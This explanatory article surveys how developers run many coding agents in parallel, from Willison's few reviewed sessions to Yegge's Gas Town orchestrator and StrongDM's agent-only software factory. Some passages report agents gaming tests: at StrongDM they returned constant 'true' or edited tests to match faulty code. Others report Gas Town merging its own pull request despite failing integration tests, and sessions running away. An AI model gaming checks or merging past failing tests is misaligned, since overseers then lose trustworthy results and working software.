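# Running many coding agents in parallel: what developers and companies have reported since 2025

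## What it means to run coding agents in parallel

Running coding agents in parallel means giving separate programming tasks to several AI agents at the same time and supervising them together. A coding agent is an AI model that edits files, runs commands and tests its work over many steps, with little or no prompting in between. Agents take on a whole task, whereas earlier AI tools for programmers mostly completed the line someone was typing. Since 2025, a growing number of developers have run several agents at once.

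Developers disagree about how many coding agents to run in parallel and how closely to check their work. Some run only a few and read what the agents write. Others run dozens or more and rely on tests and other agents to do the checking. Still others tried running agents in parallel and concluded that each extra agent takes more of their attention than it saves. The disagreement is partly about terms, because people use the word "agent" for quite different things.

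### The work cycle and the wait inside it

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the manual for one widely used coding agent, describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, acts, checks the result, and repeats. Asked to fix failing tests, the agent might run the tests to see which fail, read the error messages, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again. It stops when it judges the task complete or needs something from the user.

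The person writes the task, approves actions the agent may not take alone, answers its questions and checks the result. How often the agent interrupts depends partly on its settings. In Claude Code's manual mode, it asks before every file edit and command. In auto mode, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the person. The person can also stop the agent mid-task or type a correction that it reads after the current step. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes an agent that is asked to add a "like" button. The agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns what should be a working feature, which the person still has to check. A session is one such running conversation, with its own task and history.

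The person has little to do between making a request and getting the result. When OpenAI launched its Codex agent in May 2025, it said tasks typically took 1 to 30 minutes (*Introducing Codex*, 2025). Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mentioned 15 to 25 minutes as the length of their longer runs. Much longer runs are rare. *SWE-chat* (2026) covers real coding sessions from January to September 2026, in which only about one agent turn in a thousand lasted more than 55 minutes and the median length hardly changed.

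Many waits are shorter and more awkward. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) deals with waits of 15 seconds to several minutes. In the recordings behind *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), people building software through prompts spent a quarter of the time waiting for the tool to generate something. They spent 61% of that waiting time just watching the spinner and only 13% on productive work.

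Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who regularly run parallel sessions and found that idle time consistently prompted them to start another one. Lyons (2026), in *Using Multiple Coding Agents, Part I*, adds that senior developers used to making steady progress all day find it uncomfortable to wait without knowing when they will get back to work. Running more sessions can fill that time with supervision. One developer interviewed for *ParallelPilot*, who had five or six agents running, was answering their questions or redirecting them almost constantly, and compared it to coding full-time again.

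### Three sessions from launch to merge

Long and colleagues give the example of a developer who opens three sessions: one for a frontend feature (something users see), one for a backend bug (a fault in the server programs) and one for writing tests. If the code belonged to an online shop, the feature might be a page listing a customer's past orders, and the bug might make some order totals a cent too high. The tests might be small programs that run the code for order totals and compare the results with the expected ones.

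All the code is in a repository, a project folder with a history recorded by the version-control program Git. Three agents editing the same folder could overwrite each other's files, so the developer gives each session a worktree, which is a separate working copy of the repository. Each worktree has its own branch, a line of changes that stays separate from the main code until someone merges it. In Claude Code, the developer can create a worktree by adding one option to the command that starts the session.

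The developer types three task descriptions and the agents start work. A few minutes later, the backend session traces a fault to prices being stored as fractions of a dollar, and stops to ask whether it should switch to whole cents. The developer says yes. The frontend session has finished by then, so the developer reviews the new page and asks for a dark theme as well. Meanwhile, the session writing tests has stopped on an error, and nobody has noticed. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed missed errors and requests for clarification more consistently than any other signal.

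When each session finishes, it opens a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the main code. A reviewer, usually a person and sometimes another agent, reads the changes and accepts them or sends them back. The project's automated tests also run on each of the three branches, and all three pass.

The backend fix merges without trouble, but the frontend page causes a merge conflict, which occurs when two changes edit the same lines and version control cannot combine them automatically. Both branches had rewritten the same line in a file that defines which order details the server sends to the browser. The developer reads both versions, writes a line that serves both purposes, and merges.

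The shop now has a worse problem. Totals arrive in cents, but the new page still prints them as dollars, so an order of $42 appears as $4,200. The two changes touched different files and Git merged them without warning, but they don't work together, which is called a semantic conflict. Luckily, the tests session wrote its tests against the old code and expected 42.00. When its branch is combined with the updated main code, the tests, which had passed on their own branch an hour earlier, get 4200 and fail, and the developer looks for the reason.

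Better planning could have prevented both problems, but less of the work would have run in parallel. Before any agent starts, the tool that Long and colleagues built checks a list of tasks for those that edit the same file or depend on another task's output, and recommends doing them in sequence. Anthropic's *Parallel sessions and subagents* likewise tells engineers to put tasks that share files into a single session, one after another. Under these rules, the developer would have started the afternoon with one agent on the backend fix, and left the shop's order page and its tests until that was done.

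### What "number of agents" can mean

The shop's developer ran three attended sessions, meaning sessions in which a person answers the agent's questions and checks its results. Reports about parallel agents often count something other than attended sessions.

A session can start agents of its own, called subagents, which it directs in place of a person. They usually do a side task and return a summary to that session. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes a command that splits one large change among 5 to 30 subagents, each with its own worktree and pull request. An orchestrator is a program or agent that hands out tasks to other agents and collects their work. In Anthropic's agent teams, for instance, one session leads and assigns tasks to the rest.

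Background jobs run without anyone in the conversation and return results only at the end. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) gives examples from the company's own work, such as sorting each day's new bug reports or summarising failed test runs. The jobs start on a schedule, and their results go into a queue for a person to review.

Suppose a developer has four sessions open one day and answers their questions. Two of the sessions are each running a large renaming job with 18 subagents. The night before, a script started 360 background jobs, one for each small code library the company maintains, to replace an outdated component and run the tests. In the morning, the developer read a one-page list of the eleven jobs that failed.

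| What the developer counts | Sum | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attended sessions | 4 | 4 |
| Attended sessions and their subagents | 4 + 36 | 40 |
| Attended sessions, subagents and background jobs | 4 + 36 + 360 | 400 |

All three figures are correct, and whichever one is used, the developer attended to the same four conversations and one page. The total also differs from the number of agents running at once. If the two renaming jobs ran at different hours and the overnight script ran its jobs twenty at a time, no more than 22 agents ever ran at the same time.

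Tools differ in which agents they count. Anthropic's *Agent view* documents a screen that lists a person's background sessions, with those needing an answer near the top. Subagents don't get their own rows, so someone who counts the rows will report fewer agents than someone who counts everything that ran. The screen also shows how a job can change category, since a person who answers a background session's question is then attending to it.

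### How the practice spread

The first tools made no special provision for running more than one agent at a time. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced Claude Code as a limited preview that ran in the command line, the text window where programmers type instructions to a computer. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, recorded the release on 24 February 2025. OpenAI released its own command-line agent that April. On 16 May it added the cloud version of Codex, which ran each task in a separate environment on remote computers. OpenAI was by then recommending that users assign well-defined tasks to several agents at once.

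Code editors and project sites added features for running agents in parallel in autumn 2025. GitHub's *Introducing Agent HQ* (2025) announced a "mission control" for assigning, steering and tracking several agents; GitHub's *November '25 enterprise roundup* (2025) dates this to 28–29 October. Version 2.0 of the Cursor editor, which Willison noted on 29 October, could run up to eight agents on a single prompt, each in its own copy of the code, so eight agents can mean eight attempts at one task (Cursor, *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*). Google's Antigravity, which has a separate screen for starting and observing agents, followed in November. Google's post (2025) is dated the 20th, but Willison (2025) was trying the program on the 18th.

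Looking back from early 2026, Lyons thought that most developers had still been making one set of code changes at a time even though the feature was available, because agents needed so much supervision and long tasks often crashed or went off course.

In 2026 the makers of coding agents turned to managing groups of them. Enthusiasts were already writing in January about Gas Town, a system for running many agents with little supervision. OpenAI released its Codex desktop app, which it called a command center for agents, on 2 February, according to the date on the company post reproduced in TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches Codex app for Mac to manage coding agents* (2026). Codex subagents became generally available on 16 March, according to Willison. Cursor 3.0 added a window for running many agents across several repositories, on the user's own machine and in the cloud. Anthropic's agent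 view and agent teams also manage groups of agents, though Anthropic still labels agent view a research preview and agent teams experimental.

### The kinds of evidence, and how each can mislead

Much of what is known comes from developers' detailed and often frank accounts of their own work. Willison began as a sceptic and changed his mind, but he has also written about losing track of a whole feature among his branches and worktrees. However, people tend to write up their most striking days, and the writers are not typical programmers. Gergely Orosz wrote in *New trend*, a newsletter article from autumn 2025, that he had heard of successful parallel work only from senior engineers, and he asked whether they were more productive or only felt that they were.

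The largest numbers come from companies, most of which sell agents. Running more agents multiplies the use of tokens, the units of text by which providers meter usage. Company reports also tend to give the volume of code and the number of agents, which are weak evidence of whether the result works. In January 2026 Cursor announced that hundreds of agents had written a web browser of over a million lines in about a week. Readers soon found that the project's automated checks were failing and that it had no build instructions. Cursor added instructions within days, and Willison then got a working browser window with some visible faults. Research papers sometimes repeat company figures. In the background to their own study, Long and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, repeat Cursor's claim that weekly pull requests doubled.

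Surveys reach more people, but they depend on people judging their own speed, which people do badly. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) recounts an experiment with early-2025 tools in which developers believed AI had shortened their tasks by 20%, but it had lengthened them by 19%.

Interviews can show how people work and why, but not how common a habit is. Long and colleagues found their 14 developers by asking on an internal mailing list for people with extensive experience of parallel sessions, so anyone who had tried the practice and dropped it was unlikely to answer. Seven of the 14 were research interns.

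Logs of real sessions don't rely on developers' memory, but adding up the time from parallel sessions can count the same minutes more than once. For example, if a developer types into three sessions within the same ten minutes, counting each session separately gives thirty minutes. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) avoids this by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting each active window once, however many sessions were open.

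Parallel work makes it harder to measure by experiment how much time AI saves. METR (2026), a research organisation that had run the early-2025 experiment, began another in August 2025. In it, 57 developers did more than 800 tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Time records also became unreliable, because people worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. For developers who had been in the earlier experiment, METR estimated that AI now shortened tasks by 18%, with an uncertainty range from 38% shorter to 9% longer. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much.

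Long and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, in which 16 developers completed 63% more tickets per minute with a new planning and monitoring tool than without it. The tasks were short, with six tickets taking about 15 minutes. Participants could run several agents in both conditions, so the result is about the tool's value and doesn't show whether several agents work better than one.

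## The case for a few sessions whose work a person reads

Developers who keep to a few sessions usually base their case on responsibility. Someone has to answer for a program when it loses a customer's order or leaks a password, and a coding agent can't. Willison (2026) writes in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* that Claude Code, unlike a human team, has no reputation to damage by handing over bad software. The person who merges the code should therefore know what it does, which usually means reading it, so extra agents help only while that person can keep up.

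As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent takes 30 minutes to produce a change and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. Three agents produce six changes an hour, which take the full hour to check. A fourth adds two changes an hour that nobody has time to check, so twelve are waiting after a six-hour day. The developer can leave them there, in which case the fourth agent has achieved nothing, or merge them unread. Faster agents reduce the number a developer can keep up with. If a change took 15 minutes to produce, a single agent would create 40 minutes of checking an hour. The developer can run more agents only by checking each change faster.

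Reading also keeps people familiar with their own software. The programmer Armin Ronacher, whom Willison quoted in July 2026, points out that anyone who wanted to change a colleague's code used to have to read it and ask questions first. This was slow, and Ronacher thinks much of the time was wasted, but colleagues spent some of it finding out whether they still agreed about how the system worked.

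### Work that takes little checking

In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, published in October 2025, Willison (2025) recalled that he had first objected to parallel agents because he thought one model already wrote code faster than he could review it, so a second would only leave him further behind. Then, over a few weeks, he noticed that he was running several anyway. He still reviewed and landed one significant change at a time, while the other sessions did jobs that took little attention away from it. His main tools were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5-Codex, and he thought models had become good enough for this only in the previous few months.

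One such job is research. In Willison's example, a developer wonders whether Yjs, a library for shared editing, can support a note-taking tool with a Python backend, and has an agent build a rough version. The developer doesn't plan to keep the code, so they only need to see whether it runs and don't have to read it closely. Willison also borrowed a technique from the engineer Josh Bleecher Snyder, who gives an agent a very difficult task to learn where the difficulties are. The developer discards the agent's attempt, but the list of files it changed is useful.

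Agents can also answer questions about existing code, such as where a web application sets and reads its signed cookies. Willison found that a model could trace this through dozens of files in a minute or two. The agent changes nothing in the project and gives the developer a short explanation that names places in the code to look at. A wrong answer could mislead someone, but it can't break the program by itself.

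Small maintenance tasks do change the project, but the change is usually small and the stakes are low. Willison's example is a warning during the tests that the code uses an outdated feature. The agent runs the tests, finds the cause and fixes it, and anyone can see whether the warning has gone.

The remaining category is real work that the developer has specified closely. Unexpected code takes a lot of reviewing because the reader first has to work out what it is for, whether the project needs it, and whether the approach suits the project's later needs. A developer who wrote the specification answered those questions before the agent started and only has to check that the code matches. In the online shop described earlier, a line in the order page's specification asking for cents to be converted to dollars would have given the reviewer something definite to look for. This method catches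 few mistakes in the specification itself, since code that follows a bad plan will pass.

Checking takes even less effort when every session does the same task. In November 2025 Willison had six terminal windows open, each running the same prompt on a different plugin for Datasette, his open-source data tool. He said it was probably his most extreme use of parallel agents so far. He asked each agent to apply a written upgrade guide, get the tests to pass, compare one set of copied files with the originals and report any notable differences. By then he had upgraded 35 plugins and knew what a correct change looked like.

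The programmer Geoffrey Litt compares this way of working to surgery, where the surgeon operates and a support team handles the preparation. Litt does the main work himself and has agents write documentation, fix clearly specified bugs or sketch a big change while he is at lunch or asleep.

### Cherny's numbered tabs

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and leads it at Anthropic, described a larger setup in a thread he posted in January 2026. He has an obvious interest in people running more sessions. VentureBeat (2026) reported on the thread, and *How the Creator of Claude Code Actually Uses Claude Code*, a newsletter article by an engineer who met him and copied much of the setup, adds some details.

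Cherny ran five sessions in terminal tabs numbered 1 to 5, and system notifications alerted him when one needed input. He ran another five to ten on Anthropic's website. He could move sessions between the website and his computer, and he started some from his phone every morning.

He began most sessions in plan mode, where he and the agent discussed what it should do until he liked the plan. He then let the agent edit files without asking him, and it could usually finish in one attempt. His team had also already approved commands they knew were safe, which saved further interruptions. He used Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's largest and slowest model, because he had to steer it less. Whenever the team saw Claude do something wrong, they added a line about it to a shared instruction file that Claude reads in every session.

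Cherny also gave the agent a way to check its own work. For changes to the web version of Claude Code, the agent opened a browser, tested the interface and made corrections until the interface worked. One subagent simplified the finished code and another tested the program end to end. Cherny said letting an agent verify its work improves the result two- to threefold, but neither account includes a measurement to support that figure.

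Ten to fifteen sessions are a lot for one person to read. Both accounts detail how Cherny planned and tested changes, but neither covers how much of the code he read before merging it. Planning is the part of his setup that best fits the case for human checking, because he agreed on most of the work before an agent began it. His session count soon grew, and in June 2026 he put it at thousands or tens of thousands on some days, with other agents writing the prompts, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code, says there are days he* (2026).

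The engineer who copied the January setup liked it but thought switching between sessions had probably become the bottleneck. They were doubtful about letting agents loop unattended for hours, which needs a nearly perfect specification, and did so only on less important side projects.

Anthropic's training lesson on parallel sessions recommends that engineers start with two or three, and puts the practical limit at the number of streams of work one person can review properly. Anthropic suggests that teams check whether they are running too many by tracking the changes each engineer merges per week along with the amount of rework. If both rise, the extra sessions may be producing work that people have to redo. The lesson includes no data to support the recommended number, but Anthropic has little to gain from advising restraint, since it earns more when customers run more agents.

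### Vincent's architect and implementer

The programmer Jesse Vincent took checking against a specification further than Willison did. In *How I'm using coding agents in September 2025*, Vincent (2025) describes running three or four projects in parallel on a single codebase, each in its own worktree. He runs the tests in each worktree before starting an agent, so he knows that any later failure is new.

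The agent first asks Vincent questions about his idea, one per message and preferably multiple choice. It then presents a design in sections of 200 to 300 words and asks after each whether it looks right. Vincent insists on short sections because, when an agent gives him a long block of text, he tends to tune out and assume it's probably fine.

Next, the agent writes a plan for an imaginary engineer who is skilled but has "zero context for our codebase and questionable taste". The plan breaks the work into very small tasks and lists the files to change and the tests to run for each. Vincent then opens a second session, which he calls the implementer, in the same worktree and has it read the plan. If the implementer finds mistakes, he has the first session, the architect, correct them.

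The implementer does three or four tasks and stops. Vincent asks the architect to check them, and copies questions and criticisms between the two sessions until the architect approves the work. Before the next batch, he clears the implementer's conversation and rewinds the architect's to an earlier point, so that its last review doesn't affect the next one. Friends of his get good results by asking the implementer to look at its work "with fresh eyes", but he prefers two separate sessions.

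A finished change goes to CodeRabbit, an automated review service. Vincent found it good at catching small faults and logic errors, but its comments were sometimes wrong about what the project was for. Claude tended to follow any list of instructions, even bad ones, so he told it that the review came from an outsider and asked whether the team should hire this reviewer. Claude usually recommended a strong hire, but sometimes rejected the reviewer for not taking the time to understand the project.

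With two sessions for each project, Vincent could have six to eight open for three or four pieces of work. He mostly describes reading designs and plans, while the architect and CodeRabbit do most of the code review. He is still responsible for the result, but he checks the work earlier, when he can fix a mistake by changing a sentence.

Vincent's later changes removed more of the manual work. In October 2025 he packaged his methods as a plugin for Claude Code, which Willison recommended to his readers in *Superpowers*. That December, in *Superpowers 4*, Vincent (2025) split the code review between two agents, one that compares the work with the plan and another that then looks at code quality. Either can send the work back repeatedly. By March 2026 he had also changed his mind about running the second session by hand. In *Superpowers 5*, Vincent (2026) explains that he had kept that option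 because he didn't trust subagents when they were new, but five months of use had persuaded him that they did the job much better.

That version also has a subagent check the planning documents, although Vincent still tells users to look at the specification themselves. Of the human checks, approval of the design has lasted longest. It remained in version 7.0.2, whose notes of 3 November 2026 mention asking fewer questions and getting approval before work begins (Releasebot, *Jesse Vincent Release Notes*, 2026).

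### Steinberger and Nakazawa: similar numbers, different reading

Peter Steinberger, a developer who works mostly alone, followed much less procedure. In October 2025 he was running three to eight Codex agents in a three-by-three grid of terminal windows, most of them in the same folder, according to a post that Willison (2025) quotes in *Just Talk To It*. He had tried worktrees and pull requests, but kept going back to the grid because it was fastest.

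A few months later, with GPT-5.2 available, Steinberger wrote in *What Changed Since May* that he still worked on three to eight projects at once, usually one large one and several small ones that needed little thought. He said he no longer read most of the code but watched it scroll past, looked at important parts now and then, and relied on knowing how the system fitted together. He focused on choosing languages and outside libraries and deciding how data should move through the program.

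Steinberger wrote that he was usually the bottleneck himself, even after he stopped reading his agents' work, which suggests that reading was not what had limited him to eight projects. He has to build something, try it and see how it feels before he knows what to ask for next. He also found moving between projects tiring and could do it only at home, in silence. Some months later he may have had more sessions open. In a 2026 conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a colleague estimated that he had about 15 open when they visited a company together.

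Christoph Nakazawa, who develops open-source tools and a computer game, kept reading the code and ended up with almost the same number. In *Modern Engineering Values*, Nakazawa describes working on three to six projects in 2026 with GPT-5.5 and calls discussing and reviewing code the bottleneck. Giving each project its own part of a large screen helps Nakazawa remember what is happening in each. Running several sessions in one project doesn't work for Nakazawa, because juggling unrelated changes to the same code slows review. Nakazawa built a program that makes the changes easier to read by displaying them with a guided tour written by Codex. For bugs, the agent must first write a failing test, which makes it more likely to fix the right thing.

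Nakazawa reports reviewing all code, but also says he or she sometimes ships code without studying it closely, when the tests and structure look fine and the area is easy to change later. Nakazawa's projects took in about 312,000 new lines in 30 days. Reading all of them would mean about 10,400 lines a day, or more than 20 a minute for eight hours, every day. Some of those lines may be generated files or moved code, but the volume still suggests that Nakazawa skims a good deal of the code.

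### Choosing tasks to suit the reader

All of these developers have unusual freedom to decide what their agents do. Willison works mostly on open-source software, much of it his own, and can spend a quiet half hour upgrading a plugin. Steinberger warns that his habit of committing everything straight to the main branch wouldn't work in a bigger team. Nakazawa also thinks most of the speed disappears once a change has to go through pull requests and discussion with colleagues.

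Someone employed to work on one product may have less to run in parallel, because the week's tickets may all concern the same checkout page and touch the same files. The developer could still start side sessions for research and small repairs, but a project needs only so many of those, and they tend to be worth less than the main task. While waiting for agents in other projects, Nakazawa had Codex fix 70 bugs in the computer game, which had been neglected for lack of time. The fixes presumably benefited players, but Nakazawa would otherwise have left them undone, so they are little help in judging how much sooner the important projects were finished.

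Experience also matters. In a remark that Willison reposted in October 2025, Gergely Orosz suggested that handling several agents comes naturally to senior engineers from large companies because they had already learned to oversee other people's work and make progress on their own between interruptions. But even Willison, who has 25 years of experience, called the work exhausting in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (2026).

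### Whether reading is still the best check

On 11 October 2025, six days after posting about his new use of parallel agents, Willison (2025) wrote that he suspected a key skill was sensing when he didn't need to review every line closely. He found the idea deeply uncomfortable.

By May 2026 Willison had stopped reviewing every line of code, even in production software. If he asked Claude Code for a simple web endpoint that runs a database query and returns the results, with tests and documentation, he knew it would get it right. He compared this to using another team's image-resizing service in a large company, where developers try the service and read its code only if something goes wrong. But he also felt guilty about it and saw a risk. Each time unread code turns out to be fine, he trusts the agent a little more, until one day he may trust it with something it gets wrong.

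Others think the rule about reading every line is out of date. Ball, in *Joy and Curiosity 92*, suspects that people who insist on it haven't used a model released in 2026, or haven't worked in an organisation with many engineering teams. The comparison with other teams partly holds, since no engineer in a large company reads all the code their work depends on. But somebody in the other team has normally read that code, or at least written it. When an agent writes the code, the developer who skips the review may be the only person who would have read it.

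In August 2026 Willison gave up the rule on principle. He wrote that the skill that matters is confidently telling an agent what to change and then confidently verifying that it did so. Reading every line is sometimes the way to do that, but he now thought it had never been the most effective way. The argument about responsibility still holds, but checking may take less time. If a good test cuts the ten minutes of checking to two, the same person can keep up with many more agents, though how many more depends on how far they can trust the test.

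Willison still read closely when a mistake would be serious. In September 2026 he and his collaborator Alex Garcia used Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra to search Datasette for security holes. The models helped find some very subtle ones. The two men then spent almost a week fixing the holes and reviewing the fixes. For most of the problems, one of them produced a test that exposed the hole and the other fixed it, so that two people had looked at each.

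## The case for dozens or more agents with little human reading

In the earlier example, three agents were enough to fill a developer's day because each change took ten minutes to check. Suppose tests and reviewing agents settle 19 of every 20 changes, and the developer checks only the remaining one. Checking then takes the developer half a minute per change on average, so the same person can keep up with 60 agents. People who run dozens of agents or more reason roughly this way. If people are the slow part, they should hand off every step that a test or another agent can do, and keep the goals, the design and the problems that agents can't solve.

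Human review may also have been less thorough than its defenders assume. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced a service that sends several agents to look for bugs in each pull request. Before the company used it, only 16% of its own pull requests got substantive review comments; afterwards, 54% did. Anthropic sells the service, and a comment may not point to a real fault. Still, the 16% figure suggests that people approved a lot of code with little comment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) makes a similar case about approving an agent's commands one by one, reporting that the company's automated check caught more dangerous commands in testing than manual review did.

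Steve Yegge, who has programmed for 40 years, compares the role to that of a lead engineer over several teams. In an early 2026 interview on the podcast Software Engineering Daily, he said a good lead engineer can discuss almost any part of a system without knowing the details of its code. Yegge expected agents to make mistakes that he would find later, as he would with human engineers. His rule was to "never watch them work" and to look only at agents that had finished, or seemed to have. He admitted he sometimes had to ask an agent how the plug-in system in his own software worked.

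### How Gas Town works

Yegge released Gas Town, an orchestrator built mainly around Claude Code, on 1 January 2026. According to the manual for version 1.0.0, published that April (pkg.go.dev, *Gas Town*, 2026), coordinating 4 to 10 agents by hand becomes chaotic, while Gas Town can comfortably run 20 to 30.

Suppose the online shop wants to let customers return items. The developer types this into a conversation with the Mayor, a Claude Code session that coordinates all the others. The Mayor splits the job into tasks, perhaps a returns form, a refund calculation and a confirmation email, and enters them in a stored task list called Beads. The list records which tasks depend on which, so the email can wait for the refund calculation while work on the form begins. The Mayor gives each ready task to a worker agent, called a polecat, with its own worktree. The worker does that one task, submits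 its branch to a merge queue and ends its session. When all the tasks are finished, the Mayor gives the developer a summary.

An agent may crash halfway through a task, or its conversation may grow too long for the model to use well. In an ordinary session, much of what the agent knew about the job would then be lost. Gas Town keeps the task, the agent's identity and its messages outside the conversation, under version control. According to an engineer's essay, *Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town*, a new session loads the agent's identity, task, progress and any waiting mail. If it has an assigned task, it must start immediately, without asking anyone. An agent that is running out of room in its conversation writes a message to the next session before it stops.

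Agents can also get stuck without crashing, so Gas Town has several layers of monitoring. An ordinary program sends a signal every three minutes, and an agent called the Deacon patrols all the projects. Each project also has a Witness, an agent that looks for stuck workers and prods them or moves their task to a fresh session. Problems that workers can't solve go to the Deacon, then to the Mayor, and only then to the person. The shop's developer might hear nothing until an agent needs to know how many days customers have to return an item.

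Agents, rather than the program itself, make almost all the decisions. The monitors are agents too, so supervision also uses tokens, and *Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town* points out that the number of monitors seems to grow with the number of workers. Its larger objection is that the design is all about keeping agents moving. An agent that uses the wrong tool, or the right tool at the wrong time, often produces a plausible result without crashing anything. In the shop, a Witness should notice a worker that has done nothing for an hour, but it has no particular reason to notice one that refunds the delivery charge by mistake. Klabnik, in *How to think about Gas Town*, called the project "aggressively not rigorous", though he hadn't used it and thought that relaxing rigour was reasonable in an experiment.

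### Lost designs and runaway sessions

Yegge was open about how much went wrong. When he gave agents hard design problems, about eight in ten got done and the rest got lost. Sometimes he could find the missing design, and sometimes he had to start again. He once had to kill 320 runaway Claude Code sessions, each using about a gigabyte of memory.

Yegge said he was exhausted and took naps throughout the day, even though he wasn't watching the agents. He compared himself to a factory manager with a clever but clueless new team. Part of the work was finding enough for the agents to do. In *Gas Town's Agent Patterns, Design Bottlenecks, and Vibecoding at Scale*, skybrian quotes Yegge as saying that Gas Town gets through plans so quickly that it needs a lot of design to keep it supplied. The 60 agents in the example above would need 120 new tasks an hour, and somebody would have to decide whether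 those tasks are worth doing.

Yegge told most people not to use Gas Town yet. He said only Opus 4.5 was strong enough to run it reliably, and even then it often broke. He thought the average developer would be able to trust an orchestrator's work after one or two more generations of models, around the summer. He also wouldn't recommend Gas Town for building software for the general public. He said that for most of his own projects, "Nothing has to work at all". Beads was the exception because other people relied on it. It had more test code than program code, but he was a month behind on having agents review it and assumed the code was garbage.

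Better models did not fix Gas Town's problems. In that interview, Yegge said Anthropic staff had seen many of Gas Town's roles as workarounds for faults in their model, and he expected the structure to become simpler as models learned to do their jobs. In *Steve's Press*, Yegge acknowledged that this hadn't happened by May. Yegge (2026) reported in *Welcome to Gas City* that by then he had moved all his own work to a successor. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in August, Yegge wrote that he had only ever used Gas Town to build itself, and that it fell apart with Opus 4.7, which always tried to adjust Gas Town a little more before starting on the real work.

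### What outside users got

Other people used it to build different things. One Hacker News commenter had it make a very simple to-do app with only one real prompt, apart from helping it around its own bugs. The commenter thought a single agent would have needed several prompts and corrections, but would have finished in about the same time and used far fewer tokens.

Tim Sehn, who founded the database company DoltHub and once worked with Yegge at Amazon, tried Gas Town twice. DoltHub's *A Day in Gas Town* (2026) describes the first attempt, in which he asked it to fix four tests in his company's main product at once. The output went by too fast to follow, and he felt noticeably stressed. Gas Town then merged one of its own pull requests even though the integration tests were failing. Sehn shut it down, and a colleague had to restore the repository. He rejected all four of the resulting pull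 requests. The hour cost about $100, roughly ten times as much as an hour with one Claude Code session.

Two months later Sehn gave Gas Town a week. DoltHub's *A Week In Gas Town* (2026) describes how he chose a project whose code he wouldn't be tempted to read, in a programming language he hadn't used for over 20 years. He wanted to replace the storage layer of SQLite, a small and very widely used database, with a design from his company's database, Dolt, which can branch and merge tables as Git does files. He had Gas Town running by 11 a.m., and by 4 p.m. all 87,000 of SQLite's acceptance tests passed. By the evening the new database could also save and compare versions. He had thought there was an even chance of getting one such feature by the end of the week.

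On the third day, Sehn had the agents write tests for the three defining properties of Dolt's kind of storage, to check that they had really built it. These tests also passed. Then a colleague suggested a performance benchmark that uses fairly large databases, and the new program was slow and kept crashing. On the fifth day, Sehn told Claude to compare its storage code with Dolt's. Claude found that it had ignored the feature that makes Dolt's storage fast, which is editing data in place. The first repair worked only for data arranged in two levels. Sehn repeated the comparison a few times until he thought the storage was right, but he still suspected that the indexes were broken.

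The first day went so well in large part because SQLite's tests describe in great detail what a database must do for its users. But SQLite's developers had written them for a different kind of storage, so the tests couldn't show whether the new storage was the kind Sehn had asked for. The agents' own tests didn't show it either. Sehn, who read none of the code, found the problem through a colleague's suggestion and almost eight years of work on Dolt.

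By the fourth day Sehn was talking only to the Mayor, because debugging and performance work were hard to divide. He was delighted with the result, which cost $3,000. His company has an interest in Gas Town's success, since Gas Town by then stored its tasks in Dolt.

### StrongDM's software factory

At StrongDM, a security software company, a three-person team that started in July 2025 was not allowed to write or review code. Co-founder Justin McCarthy set out the team's rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026). According to StrongDM, people define what the system should do, which scenarios it must handle and which constraints matter. Agents then write the code, test it and revise it until it meets the specification.

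The team first relied on ordinary tests, and the agents cheated. If a test checks only that a function returns "true", the quickest way to pass is to write a function that always returns "true". An agent that can edit the tests can also change them to match faulty code.

McCarthy's team therefore wrote "scenarios", each describing a user's task from beginning to end. The team often keeps them outside the codebase to hide them from the coding agents. An AI model then judges the results. Much of StrongDM's software contains AI agents, which may respond differently to the same request, so a single pass or fail means little. The team instead measures "satisfaction", the share of observed runs that would probably satisfy the user.

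For example, running 50 scenarios 20 times each gives 1,000 runs. If the judge accepts 970 of them, satisfaction is 97%. The score would be the same whether the 30 failures were all clumsy messages or 20 of them came from one scenario in which someone who has left the company can still open its files. Anyone using the score has to look at which runs failed as well as how many.

The scenarios need other companies' services to run against. StrongDM's product manages people's permissions across services such as Slack, Google Drive and the login service Okta, which limit how often a program may call them. The team therefore had agents build working copies of six services. As Willison (2026) understood it in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it build an imitation. Their standard for compatibility was the service's popular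 client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to connect to it. The copies let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour and try failures that would be dangerous on the real service. Willison saw simulated employees introduce themselves in the copy of Slack before asking for access to other systems.

Keeping scenarios away from the coding agent makes cheating harder, but it doesn't help with situations nobody has thought of. This matters a great deal for security software, because attackers look for such situations. A copy of a service can also differ from the real one in behaviour that the documentation leaves out and the client libraries never use. Aktagon's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) warns that the judge may have the same weaknesses as the agent that wrote the code. If both misunderstand how Okta treats a suspended account, the agent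 will write the wrong behaviour and the judge will accept it.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that existing law assumes someone has looked at the work, but that nobody at StrongDM examined the code, the test that passed it or the copied service it ran on. This may understate people's role, since StrongDM says they define the scenarios, though deciding that a scenario should exist is different from checking that the test for it works.

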